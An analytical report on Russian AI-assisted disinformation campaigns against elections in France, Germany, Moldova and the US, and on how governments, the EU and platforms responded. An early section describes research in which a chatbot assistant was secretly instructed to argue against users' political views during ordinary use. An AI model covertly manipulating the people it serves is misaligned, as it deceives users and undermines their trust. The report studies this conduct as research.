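The AI systems moved opinion about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did, compared with about eight points for the human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more.

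The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, that number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

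These participants had agreed to a discussion that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

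After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved one percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so there may have been no effect. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a very small change. In another group, a single open conversation about the subject moved support by 21 points.

The secret arguments had little effect partly because many users never saw them. After five weeks, only a third of users had received one. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of users still had not received an argument by the end. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

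Users also rated the assistant as more biased than an unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that secretly tried to persuade its customers might lose some of them.

### Do these results apply to fake videos and posts?

A Storm-1516 video is more like the chatbot's passing remarks than like a 14-minute debate, because people come across it while doing something else, it makes only a few claims, and it cannot answer objections. The AI's advantage over human experts depended on making many claims quickly, so that advantage should largely disappear in a short video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements, which suggests conversation works better than one-way messages.

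Fakes may have a strength that these experiments did not test, because the chatbots argued about policies, while a fake provides invented evidence about a person. Someone who believes the false claim that Robert Habeck abused a young woman has a strong reason not to vote for him, whatever they think of his policies. Researchers could study this with an invented politician and tell participants the truth afterwards, though participants would have no existing loyalty to that politician.

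If a video's effects fade as quickly as a conversation's, a smear from August would have had little influence by the German election in February. The forged ballots appeared in the last week of the campaign, so their effect had to last only a few days.

Repetition could make up for weak individual posts, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have met before (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, a 2025 study, describes how operators exploit this by posting the same text many times, and considers whether AI could help by rewording it. However, *Don't Panic (Yet)* reports that the effect disappears when people distrust the source, and that repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely.

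Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. Most of the networks struggled mainly to find an audience, and better AI does little to solve that problem.

### The case that the threat is overstated

Simon and Altay argue that people have overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections. They wrote mainly about the 2024 elections, but their reasons also apply to foreign campaigns that use little AI.

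One reason is that mass persuasion is difficult even with a lot of money. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Yet when Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own, their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable received an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. A few videos from throwaway accounts are unlikely to do much better.

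Voters also have existing loyalties, interests and experiences, and they choose much of what they read. Simon and Altay add that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more in 2024 than AI did. They think the attention to AI distracts from older threats to democracy, such as keeping people from voting and intimidating election officials.

The operators' own claims of success are also suspect, because a contractor's next payment may depend on the numbers it reports. It can present inflated views, or foreign news reports about its own exposure, as proof of success. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor that runs Doppelgänger, and concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, also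 examined leaked files from the operation, and titled his *Foreign Affairs* article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", according to Lawfare.

This is a strong case against claims that Russian fakes decided an election, but it is weaker as a general judgement. Most of the advertising research comes from the United States, where most voters have firm party loyalties, and Moldovan voters may be easier to persuade. The experiments also tested open campaigning, not forged evidence of crimes. The leaked documents concern Doppelgänger, which was among the less successful networks, so they are weak evidence about Storm-1516. An average effect near zero can also still matter if the margin is as small as the BSW's, and Velez and colleagues make the same point about their own result.

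### What if votes are the wrong measure?

People who take the threat more seriously can accept most of this and still argue that the campaigns do damage in other ways. A false story can harm the person it accuses even if it changes nobody's vote. It can also harm someone with no public role, such as Lionel Torres, whose face appeared in the fake video about Brigitte Macron. Macron and Habeck faced accusations of sexual abuse that anyone can still find online. We don't need a survey to establish such harm, although nobody has measured how serious or lasting it was.

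A story can also become influential without a large audience if prominent people repeat it. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the false claim about Zelensky's yachts, according to Wack and colleagues. J. D. Vance, one of the politicians who repeated it, voted against an aid package for Ukraine on 6 December 2023, according to Facta. The vote is poor evidence that the story influenced him, since he had already opposed such aid when he ran for the Senate in 2022. But the story gave opponents of aid a vivid argument, and a senator who repeats a claim brings it to people who would never have visited DC Weekly.

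Pickup of this kind is the best reason to treat Storm-1516 differently from the other networks. It also makes the effect harder to measure. People who hear a false claim from a politician they support may never learn where it came from, and surveys of people who saw the original post would miss them. Simon and Altay reply that politicians' influence is limited too, since voters stop following their party when its position conflicts too strongly with their own interests or opinions. That objection applies better to policies than to invented facts, which most voters cannot check against their own experience.

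The most far-reaching concern is that people who encounter enough fakes may stop believing genuine news, and that a politician caught on a real recording can say it was fabricated. The EEAS warns that AI-generated content erodes trust in information generally, but gives no measurements of such a decline.

Some of the sceptics' own evidence makes this worry plausible. According to *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news but too doubtful of true news. More fakes could make them doubt true news even more, and so could constant warnings about fakes.

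CREST criticises Western analysts for looking mostly at short-term effects, although some Russian operations have broader aims. Repeated surveys over several years could reveal a decline in trust in France, Germany, Moldova or the United States. It would be harder to measure how much of that decline foreign fakes caused, because scandals, economic trouble and domestic politicians' lies also reduce trust, and there is no similar country free of such fakes to compare them with.

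## What did governments and platforms do, and did the campaigns stop?

The campaigns did not stop. Russian networks that had targeted France, Germany and the United States in 2025 were active in all three countries again in 2026. No government or platform response has been shown to have reduced their activity, though some may have kept individual fakes from spreading further. There is little evidence either way for Moldova, which held no national election in 2026.

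France publicly exposed operations, Germany mostly monitored them, and Moldova relied heavily on help from the EU. The United States closed or shrank the offices that did this work.

### France: quick exposure and mockery

VIGINUM, which France set up in 2021, tries to detect and expose false claims before they spread widely, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. It faced a prominent test on 5 February 2026. At 1.22 a.m., NewsGuard warned Victor Cousin, a reporter for *Le Parisien*, that someone had apparently stolen his identity. A fake news site had put his name and photograph on a story that falsely tied Emmanuel Macron to the American sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

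The site went offline later that day, but by then the story had drawn more than a million views. Cousin says VIGINUM publicised the attack quickly, so news coverage focused on the detection rather than the accusation. This matters because Storm-1516's operators need journalists and politicians to pick up their stories. But there is no similar fake that VIGINUM left alone to compare this one with, so we can't tell how much further it would have spread without the publicity.

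In September 2025 the French foreign ministry also set up an X account, FrenchResponse, to answer critics. It posts in English and mocks Russian accounts and supporters of Donald Trump. When a Fox News presenter called Macron "short-sighted" for suggesting retaliation against Trump's tariff threats over Greenland, the account replied that colonialism doesn't work, "trust us". Answering openly stated opinions is ordinary public diplomacy, and nobody has shown that the account affects covert networks.

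*Ingérences étrangères* (Paquette, 2026) reported that French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu decided in June 2026 to give VIGINUM more resources. In October the French Senate examined a bill to strengthen the state's tools against foreign interference, but senators thought the bill did not go far enough.

Exposing a fake can also spread its claims, because a warning can reach more people than the fake itself. In summer 2026, pro-Russian operators targeted three contenders for the 2027 presidential election, Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reports that the media covered these attempts widely, but very few internet users saw the fakes directly. Many French people probably learned of the accusations only from reports that they were false. VIGINUM's deputy head thinks the operators want that kind of attention.

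### Germany: a protest and a small monitoring group

In December 2025, Germany blamed Russia for Storm-1516's election campaign and summoned the Russian ambassador. The summons made the accusation formal but did not take any money, servers or accounts away from the operators.

The interior ministry also runs a project group called PG ZEAM, which includes officials from the chancellery, the foreign and justice ministries and the federal press office. It cannot investigate or impose penalties. EUalive's *Germany is exposed to sharper Russian disinformation* (2026) reports that roughly 10 to 20 people monitor operations daily but do not act against them. According to the article, VIGINUM has broader powers and a larger budget, and it exposed one campaign against Macron within two days.

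Many critics believe Germany needs only money and political will to build an agency like France's VIGINUM. German officials are more cautious, because they take free speech seriously and spreading disinformation is not in itself a crime. That is a good argument against ordering platforms to delete false posts, but a weaker one against an agency that mainly publishes evidence about networks. Publishing evidence doesn't remove posts or punish anyone, although a mistaken report could label a citizen a foreign agent.

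Professionals also disagree about whether debunking helps or only spreads the material. It probably depends on how far a fake has already spread. Warning about a video with a few hundred real viewers publicizes it, but if politicians are already repeating its claims, a warning can reach people who would otherwise hear only the accusation.

A Berlin start-up ran a project called Gretchenfrage (a German term for a question that is hard to dodge) before the city's 2026 elections. Anyone could submit content for free, and the start-up's software judged whether it was genuine or probably fake. Such a service can help people who already have doubts, but those who believe a video have little reason to submit it.

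### Moldova: outside help and the problem with blocking

The EU spent about two years helping Moldova prepare. According to the EEAS, the EU trained officials, independent journalists and civil society groups, and gave its mission in Moldova a tool for analysing the media. EU diplomats also publicly rebutted the Russian foreign intelligence service's claim that the EU was preparing to occupy the country.

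The election result does not show whether the training worked. The EU also openly ran a communication campaign about the benefits of its support. Because Moldova's relationship with the EU was the main issue of the election, a sceptical voter could reasonably see that campaign as more than neutral help against disinformation.

The Moldovan authorities took thousands of websites offline on election day by blocking a hosting service. Their purpose was security, not censorship, but the case illustrates the objection that blocking also silences publishers who have done nothing wrong.

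The objection is stronger when a government blocks a news outlet because of its content or ownership. Readers lose the outlet's accurate reporting and legitimate criticism along with its propaganda, and the governing party may benefit. Supporters of blocking can reply that an outlet secretly paid by a foreign state deceives its readers, and that fact-checking takes too long during an election campaign. This is convincing only if the authorities publish evidence of the foreign control and a court can review the decision in time. ODIHR's observers criticised Moldova's late exclusion of candidates for a similar reason.

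### The United States: closing the offices

On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which countered hostile governments' attempts to influence American politics. According to CyberScoop (2025), she wrote in a memo that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

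On 16 April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed R/FIMI, the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. The Global Engagement Center had shut in December 2024 after Congress did not extend its mandate, The Japan Times reported. The Biden administration then reorganised it as R/FIMI.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Trump established in his first term, still exists but does less. During the 2024 election it ran a war room with state and local officials, briefed reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency would be "largely absent" for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands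 of election security workers since Trump returned to office.

The administration's main argument is about censorship. In *To protect free speech the censorship industrial complex must be dismantled*, Rubio (2025) wrote that R/FIMI was the old center under a new name, with the same employees. He accused such bodies of having "nearly destroyed America's long free speech history". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025) that the closure would keep taxpayers' money from being used "to silence American voices".

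Critics replied that the office dealt with foreign campaigns. Liana Keesing of Issue One, an American advocacy group, said that stopping such campaigns should have bipartisan support and that the closure eroded critical protections.

The dispute is partly about how to separate foreign speech from American speech. The false video about USAID and film stars probably came from Russia, but Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. A government warning about the video would also have been a judgement on their posts, and pressure on X to remove it would have restricted what they could say. The censorship argument therefore addresses a real risk. It is a much weaker reason to stop helping election officials, because telling a county clerk that a video of torn ballots is fake doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

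After the closures, state officials and companies reported getting less federal help before the midterms, according to *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The intelligence agencies still tracked the operations, and in October 2026 they gave Congress a classified report on Russian efforts. Two Democrats on the intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, told reporters about it. So part of the public warning came from opposition politicians, whom many Republican voters had less reason to trust than an agency.

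The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) describes how the second Trump administration undid defences built under Barack Obama, Biden and Trump himself. But Russian operators had targeted the 2024 election heavily while the FBI task force and the State Department's center still existed, so it would go too far to blame their closure for Russia's activity in 2026.

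### What can EU sanctions do?

The EU can sanction a person or organisation if it can identify them and their conduct falls under one of its sanctions regimes. All member states must agree, so a single government can block the sanctions. The decision is political and does not require a criminal conviction.

By March 2026, the EU had sanctioned more than 200 people and organisations for information manipulation, most of them under a sanctions regime covering threats to Ukraine's territorial integrity, according to the EEAS. They include the Social Design Agency, which runs Doppelgänger; John Mark Dougan, who maintains the CopyCop sites; and TigerWeb, the company that VIGINUM links to Portal Kombat. Sanctions can freeze their assets in the EU, ban them from travelling there and bar European companies from providing them with money or services.

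Sanctions are most effective when the target needs something in Europe, such as a bank account or a server. Dougan lives in Russia, so a travel ban and an asset freeze may affect him little. The listing could still make it harder for him to rent European servers, although operators who register sites under invented names can try to hide who the customer is.

The EU also cannot freeze the assets of someone it has not identified, and the EEAS left most of the incidents of 2025 unattributed. But the EU can sanction someone in a network without first establishing who directs the whole network. It sanctioned Dougan even though its own analysts still classed Storm-1516 as unattributed.

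On 2 December 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that the French media regulator, Arcom, had formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block access in France to the accounts of sanctioned Russian media and figures. The accounts had remained available there despite the sanctions because the platforms had ignored Arcom's earlier letters or had only stopped the accounts from earning money.

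The EEAS now wants to combine sanctions with police work and platform regulation to make operations more expensive to run. It acknowledges in its report that "exposure alone does not stop operations". The plan is fairly well suited to countering these networks because they buy much of what they need. A French official told *The Economist* that Storm-1516's operators pay cooperative accounts per click, and such payments can leave traces. The EEAS cites a 2025 police operation in which European officers arrested seven people and dismantled a service behind 49 million fake accounts, but it does not connect that service with any of the networks described here.

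AI weakens this plan by making lost websites and articles cheaper to replace. Russia also has money to spend. It planned to give its state-controlled media 146.3 billion roubles (about 1.56 billion euros) in 2026, 7% more than in 2025, though most of that presumably pays for open broadcasting.

Doppelgänger's operators scaled back some of their work in 2025, which is the best evidence that pressure works. But sanctions, Meta's enforcement or the operators' own priorities could each explain the reduction, and the Social Design Agency stayed in business despite the pressure.

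### What happened in 2026?

The table lists some of the best-documented fakes of 2026 in France, Germany and the United States. The reach figures are not comparable because some are view counts for a single post or video and others cover a whole campaign.

| When | Target | Fake | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | France | Macron had links to Epstein | Over 1 million views |
| Before the March local elections | France | A Paris candidate would turn the Centre Pompidou into a migrant shelter | It flopped |
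| Summer | France | False stories about Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal | Very few direct viewers |
| Before the Saxony-Anhalt election | Germany | Someone destroyed postal votes for the AfD | No figure |
| From early September | United States | Film stars and singers urge people not to vote for Democrats | Up to 200,000 recorded views in an hour, inflated by bots |
| 20 October | United States | A Senate candidate committed sexual assault | About 857,000 views in 24 hours for one video |

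**France.** The operators focused particularly on Glucksmann, a vocal critic of the Kremlin. They used fake documents, AI-generated voices and false social media posts against him and Philippe, according to The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026). An entry in the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* attributes the deepfakes to Storm-1516 and says the campaign also targeted Glucksmann's partner, Léa Salamé, and the journalist Edwy Plenel. An AI model wrote that entry, so it is weak evidence for the details.

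*Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?* (Laborde, 2026) describes three targeted candidates as among the most pro-Ukrainian in the race. This supports the view that French backing for Ukraine attracts the attacks and suggests that the operators were looking beyond Macron, who cannot run again.

The available counts suggest that activity increased. *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques* (David, 2026) reported that Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez said on 20 October that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer. If he was counting from late June, that is about 25 a month, compared with about 12 a month in VIGINUM's count for the 13 months to early April. The minister may have used a broader definition, and a better-funded agency finds more operations, so the true increase could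 be much smaller. But the figures don't support the idea that exposure had discouraged the operators.

NewsGuard's totals imply that views of Storm-1516's stories about France fell from 14 million a month in 2025 to 11.5 million a month in January and February 2026, or about 23 million over the two months. Two months are too short a period to show a decline, since one successful story could reverse the difference.

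**Germany.** The state election in Saxony-Anhalt came less than a year after Germany publicly blamed Russia for the 2025 campaign. According to EUalive, the authorities recorded unprecedented activity, which targeted centrist parties and not the AfD or the BSW. One false story accused the conservative candidate for state premier of detaining young refugees. Another, later linked to Storm-1516, claimed that someone had found destroyed postal ballots cast for the AfD. Storm-1516 had used almost the same story in Hamburg in 2025, so Germany's accusation evidently did not stop the group from reusing it.

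**Moldova.** The operators of Storm-1516 and Operation Overload have already shifted to targeting Armenia, so fewer fakes about Moldova in 2026 would not show that its defences had worked. Moldova's next national election campaign will be a fairer test.

**The United States.** By September 2026, US intelligence had found new Russian operations aimed at the midterms, some using AI, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). Operation Overload's accounts posted deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that view counts on such posts rose quickly and then stopped rising, with almost no likes or reposts. The network was still active but had as much trouble reaching a real audience as in 2025.

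Storm-1516 had more success with two videos that baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), an account with few followers posted them, 15 apparent bots shared them at once, and about 12 hours later three large accounts posted one of the videos. At least one of the three had advertised for paid partnerships.

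Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the Russians had used the same methods in half a dozen other countries, all in Europe, in the previous six months. His statement is the clearest evidence that the responses of 2025 had not stopped the Russian campaigns.

X responded within about two days. By late on 21 October, it had suspended the account that first posted the videos and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had deleted their posts. By then, one of the videos had more than half a million views. The first account was a month old and easy to replace. Losing the large one probably hurt the operators more, because an account with a real following takes much longer to build.
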